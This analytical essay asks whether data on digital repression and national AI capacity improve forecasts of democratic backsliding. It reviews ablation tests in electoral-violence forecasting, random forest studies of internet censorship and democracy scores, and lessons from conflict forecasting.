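Some researchers have forecast democratic decline and others have measured digital repression and national AI capacity, but no published study appears to have compared forecasts of backsliding for the same countries with and without such data. The closest test involved forecasts of violence and intimidation around elections. Adding digital data reduced the forecast error by about 1 or 2 percent, which could be chance.

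### Digital data in V-Dem's forecasts

V-Dem's forecasts draw on more than 400 variables, which could easily include the Digital Society Project's indicators, but V-Dem does not mention them when it describes the data behind its two forecasting projects. No one has published accuracy scores for models with and without these indicators, and there is no earlier version of the forecasts to compare with.

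If the regime-transition model, PART, did include the indicators, it could have learned little from them, because the model used for the first back-test forecast would have had digital ratings for only ten of its 40 years of training data.

The importance ranking by Warode and colleagues does not help answer this question either, because they do not say whether their dataset included the digital indicators.

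An outsider could run the comparison, since PART's code is public. Its developers have said they are unlikely to add new predictors unless someone else does most of the work and clearly shows that the forecasts improve.

### A test on electoral violence

The Kofi Annan Foundation publishes an Electoral Vulnerability Index that forecasts violence and intimidation in national elections. Randahl, Leis and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Forecasting Electoral Violence*. They sorted elections into three levels of violence using the worse of two V-Dem ratings, one for intimidation by the government and one for violence by anyone else. Of the 1,683 country-years with a national election between 1990 and 2023, 779 had no violence, 644 had moderate violence and 260 had severe violence.

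The researchers trained 33 random forests, each on a different bundle of variables. One bundle described the country's last election, while others contained V-Dem indices, World Bank figures or the Digital Society Project's ratings. They forecast each year from 2014 to 2023 using only earlier data, which gave 502 test cases. The published forecast is a weighted average of a few of the forests. One year ahead, it was correct about the level in 417 of 502 cases, or 83 percent.

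Two of the 33 forests make up an ablation test. One used V-Dem's broad indices and World Bank figures such as income, population and infant mortality. The other added 13 variables that the researchers call digital infrastructure, including ratings of internet filtering, social media monitoring and arrests for political content online. The team later repeated the exercise with another year of data, and *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025* (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, 2025) reports the new scores.

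| Test | Brier score without digital bundle | With digital bundle | AUC-ROC without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, one year ahead | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.909 | 0.914 |
| 2024 paper, two years ahead | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.903 | 0.905 |
| 2025 update, one year ahead | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.928 | 0.931 |
| 2025 update, two years ahead | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.922 | 0.923 |

The digital bundle helped slightly in every row, but the four rows mostly cover the same elections, so they are closer to one test than to four. Accuracy improved in two rows and worsened in the other two. In the 2024 paper, the model with digital data got four or five more elections right one year ahead, and three or four fewer two years ahead.

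The researchers did not test whether the gain was larger than chance would produce. For a gain of 0.002 over 502 elections to be significant at the 5 percent level, the standard deviation of the gain across elections would have to be below about 0.023. If one model gives a peaceful election a 50 percent chance of being peaceful and the other gives it 55 percent, their squared errors differ by almost 0.05. The standard deviation may therefore be well above 0.023, and the gain could easily be noise.

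Several features of the test also favour the digital bundle. Four of its 13 variables are V-Dem's ordinary, non-digital ratings of media access during campaigns, criticism of the government in the media, the range of views in the media, and the independence of the body that runs elections. Any of these might have produced the gain. V-Dem's experts also supplied both the digital ratings and the ratings of violence, so pessimism that affected both could link them. And the experts first rated digital politics in 2019, so the forecasts for 2014 to 2018 rest on digital ratings made after those elections. One feature works against the bundle. The training elections begin in 1990, and the first ten years gave the forests no information about digital conditions.

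An earlier version of the index included a more explicit ablation test. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Predicting Electoral Violence* (2023) describes a forecast that took the plain average of nine models, one of which used only the Digital Society Project's ratings. Removing that model left the Brier score at 0.13, the AUC-PR at 0.85 and the AUC-ROC at 0.93, and raised accuracy from 84 to 85 percent. The team kept the model because they believed it covered an important kind of information. The test did not remove all the digital data, because another model used the digital infrastructure bundle.

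The next edition replaced the nine-model average because the models were highly correlated and "did not add much to the final predictions" (Randahl, Leis and Gåsste, *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2024*). An algorithm has chosen the models' weights since then, and the results for digital data are mixed. In the 2025 edition, the models that use only digital data get no weight in the one-year forecast for 2025, but one of them gets almost 12 percent of the weight in the two-year forecast for 2026.

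The weights vary too much to show that digital data are more useful for forecasts further ahead, although the slightly larger gain two years ahead in the 2025 update would fit that. The full record of past electoral violence had 48 percent of the weight in the one-year forecast for 2017 and none in the forecast for 2023, even though it was still informative. When several models contain similar information, small changes in the data can move the weight from one to another.

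More than half of the elections had some violence or intimidation, whereas only about 4 percent of countries have an adverse regime transition in two years. A test on elections can therefore detect much smaller gains in accuracy than a test on backsliding, yet this one found almost none. However, the models forecast the level of violence, which often stays the same from one election to the next. The one-year model completely missed only one election with severe violence, in Benin in 2019, and even there it gave "none" and "moderate" about a 48 percent chance each. Forecasters of backsliding mainly want to predict surprises of this kind, and one or two cases are too few to show whether digital data would help.

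### Why 92 percent accuracy was not a forecast

Sagir and Varlioglu (2020), in *Explaining the Relationship between Internet and Democracy in Partly Free Countries*, report a much more impressive result. They used machine learning to predict the overall Freedom House scores (0 to 100) of countries rated "partly free" between 2013 and 2017. The predictors were internet use, Freedom House's measure of online censorship, and a range of economic, social and governance data. A random forest with 175 trees was 91.9 percent accurate. Online censorship was its most important variable, ahead of a governance index and education.

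The accuracy figure also has problems. Sagir and Varlioglu tried forests of different sizes and chose the one that scored best. A forest of 500 trees scored only 87.2 percent, almost five points lower. Adding trees normally makes a forest's predictions steadier, so the gap suggests that the test set was small and the scores noisy. The researchers also do not define accuracy for a numerical score. If it means 100 minus the average percentage error, the model typically missed by about four points for a country with a score of 50. By that measure, copying the previous year's score would be 96 percent accurate for a country that fell from 52 to 50.

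A bigger problem is that the model estimated each country's current score. Countries differ a lot in how democratic they are, and most change little from year to year. A model can therefore predict scores well by learning which kinds of country tend to be more democratic, without learning which ones are about to change.

The correlations in the study make it possible to work out the difference. For a simple linear model, the extra share of variation that a new variable explains is:

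Gain in R² = (r_yx − r_yb × r_bx)² ÷ (1 − r_bx²)

In Sagir and Varlioglu's data, the governance index alone explains 9 percent of the variation in the democracy score, and adding censorship raises this to 30 percent. The democracy score has a correlation of 0.30 with the governance index and −0.52 with censorship, and the index has a correlation of −0.28 with censorship.

Now suppose the task is to forecast next year's score, with this year's score as the baseline. The study does not give the correlation between the two, but 0.98 is plausible for scores that change slowly. If censorship has the same correlation of −0.52 with both years' scores, it adds almost nothing to the forecast. If its correlation with next year's score is slightly stronger, at −0.54, it adds a little more.

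| Task | Baseline | Share explained by baseline | Share explained with censorship added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain this year's score | Governance index | 9 percent | 30 percent |
| Forecast next year's score | This year's score | 96.04 percent | 96.05 percent |
| Forecast next year's score, with censorship changing slightly earlier | This year's score | 96.04 percent | 96.17 percent |

The last two rows are hypothetical examples of how a variable can rank first and still be nearly useless for a forecast. In the last row, censorship explains about 3 percent of the variation that the baseline left unexplained. That would be a real improvement, but researchers would need data from many countries and years to detect it.

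Online censorship may also be important in this study simply because Freedom House produces both the censorship measure and the democracy score, which includes civil liberties such as free expression. Sagir and Varlioglu say they could not tell whether censorship weakens democracy or governments censor more as they become less democratic.

### What internet shutdowns reveal about a regime

*Modeling Digital Repression* (Forner, 2026) used a list of 566 internet shutdowns between 1995 and 2011 and data from the Polity project. One model estimated how severe each shutdown was, and another classified the type of regime behind it. The analysis achieved over 93 percent accuracy. Forner says the models are not designed for real-time prediction, but thinks data on individual shutdowns could inform early-warning systems.

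The 93 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often each type of regime appears in the list, because always guessing the most common type might also score well.

The study also covers what kind of government was responsible for a shutdown, whereas a forecaster needs to know whether a shutdown changes a democracy's chance of declining. Answering that requires data on democracies without shutdowns too, which a list of shutdowns cannot provide. If 10 percent of democracies with a shutdown begin to decline within two years, for example, a shutdown is a warning sign when the rate for other democracies is 4 percent, but not when it is also 10 percent.

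Another limitation is that the period ends in 2011, before governments had adopted many of the tools they use now and five years before Access Now began its own list.

### New data in conflict forecasting

Forecasters of armed conflict have more experience than forecasters of democratic backsliding in adding new kinds of data to models that already include a country's history. In 2020 the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a research project based in Uppsala, Sweden, invited teams to forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa. The teams used new data and new methods, and the organisers published the results in 2022.

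One entry came from Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, of the team behind the Barcelona news-based forecasts. Their model combined the record of past violence with the topics of newspaper articles. It relied mostly on past violence, and news helped mainly with predicting rare outbreaks in countries that had been peaceful.

The organisers also combined the entries into a single forecast, which did better than the average entry. This is weak evidence that the new data improved accuracy, because averaging tends to reduce error even if every team uses the same data.

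The electoral-violence models are similar. Randahl and colleagues note that their best models all include information about the last election. Past conflict is also usually the best predictor in ViEWS. Once a model includes this history, most new variables explain little more.

Mueller and Rauh's result suggests that average scores may hide a large gain in the cases that matter most for prevention, which are countries with no recent trouble. If a technology variable reduced the error by 15 percent in those countries and nowhere else, and they accounted for a tenth of the total error, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent, which is about what the electoral-violence team found. The published scores for electoral violence cannot rule this out because they do not separate elections in countries with a peaceful record from the rest.

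### The case for expecting little gain

Technology variables may add little because other variables already contain most of the same information. A government that blocks critical websites usually puts pressure on newspapers and broadcasters too. The indices of media freedom and civil society that V-Dem uses in its Democratic Space Barometer capture much of this pressure. A model that includes these indices would probably predict a good deal of digital repression in the same countries without any digital data.

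The best evidence for this again comes from electoral violence. Randahl and colleagues trained one forest only on the full set of main digital ratings. One year ahead, its AUC-ROC was 0.917, almost the same as the 0.919 of a forest trained on V-Dem's full set of democracy indices. Its Brier score was a little worse, at 0.139 against 0.132. A forest trained on just five ratings, covering online regulation, filtering, monitoring, censorship and arrests, still predicted the right level of violence for 76 percent of elections. The digital ratings therefore predict well on their own, but they add almost nothing to a model that already has the other data.

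The digital ratings that mattered most also suggest an overlap. In the Kofi Annan Foundation's ranking for 2023, the top three were arrests for political content online, false information spread by the government, and the range of online content that the law restricts. These ratings mostly describe how a government treats its critics. Experts could probably estimate all three fairly well from what they know about the country's police, state media and courts.

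AI capacity has a different problem, since it largely follows a country's wealth and the strength of its state. No published test has added an AI readiness index to a forecasting model, but data on internet use give some idea of what to expect. Among Sagir and Varlioglu's partly free countries, internet use had a correlation of 0.57 with income per person, 0.71 with life expectancy and 0.87 with urban population. The last figure means that urban population alone accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in internet use. Internet use had almost no correlation with the democracy score (0.02).

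An AI readiness index would probably overlap with the standard covariates in much the same way, though the part that does not overlap could still be informative. For example, a poor government's heavy spending on facial recognition may reflect its priorities. A general readiness index would barely reflect that choice, and data on purchases of surveillance technology would measure it better.

### The case for expecting more

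The argument for a larger gain is mainly about the future. *AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding*, by the team that developed the 27-country pilot index, argues that existing democracy indices were built for a world before AI and record only threats that have already materialised. It also argues that backsliding may be harder to reverse than it used to be, so measuring the damage afterwards is of limited use. It favours assessing risk from small early triggers.

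This is a reasonable argument for collecting the data, but not evidence that the data improve forecasts. The argument is also hard to check, because a high exposure score for a country that has not declined could be a correct early warning or a false alarm, and it may take years to find out which.

There is better evidence that statistical relationships can change, as the link between internet use and protest seems to have done around 2010. A technology variable could help a model adjust, for example by distinguishing countries where people are content from those where surveillance prevents protest.

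Even with a technology variable, a model has to be fitted to the new pattern. If the pattern changed around 2010, only data since then can be used to estimate it, and they include few cases of backsliding. Retraining the model on recent years without a technology variable might solve part of the problem more simply.

A technology variable could also help if governments step up digital repression before they attack institutions. The evidence on the order of events is mixed. Besides the rise in censorship before elections, Villamizar-Chaparro and Wibbels found in monthly data that backsliding regimes censor more and arrest more people than democracies do outside election periods. They found few significant differences around the election itself. Yearly ratings could easily miss this pattern, and an observer who paid attention only during the vote might miss the warning.

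Yearly data would blur this rise in censorship before elections. If an election is in March, the six months before it run from September to February, with four in one calendar year and two in the next. The extra censorship therefore affects at most a third of the months covered by either year's rating. The electoral-violence models used yearly digital ratings, so their small gain does not show how much monthly data could improve the forecasts.

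However, the backsliding countries in this study were already in decline, and the extra censorship may have been mostly offline. To show that monthly data on online censorship give early warning, researchers would need to find a similar rise in stable democracies before they began backsliding, and check how often such a rise occurred in democracies that stayed stable.
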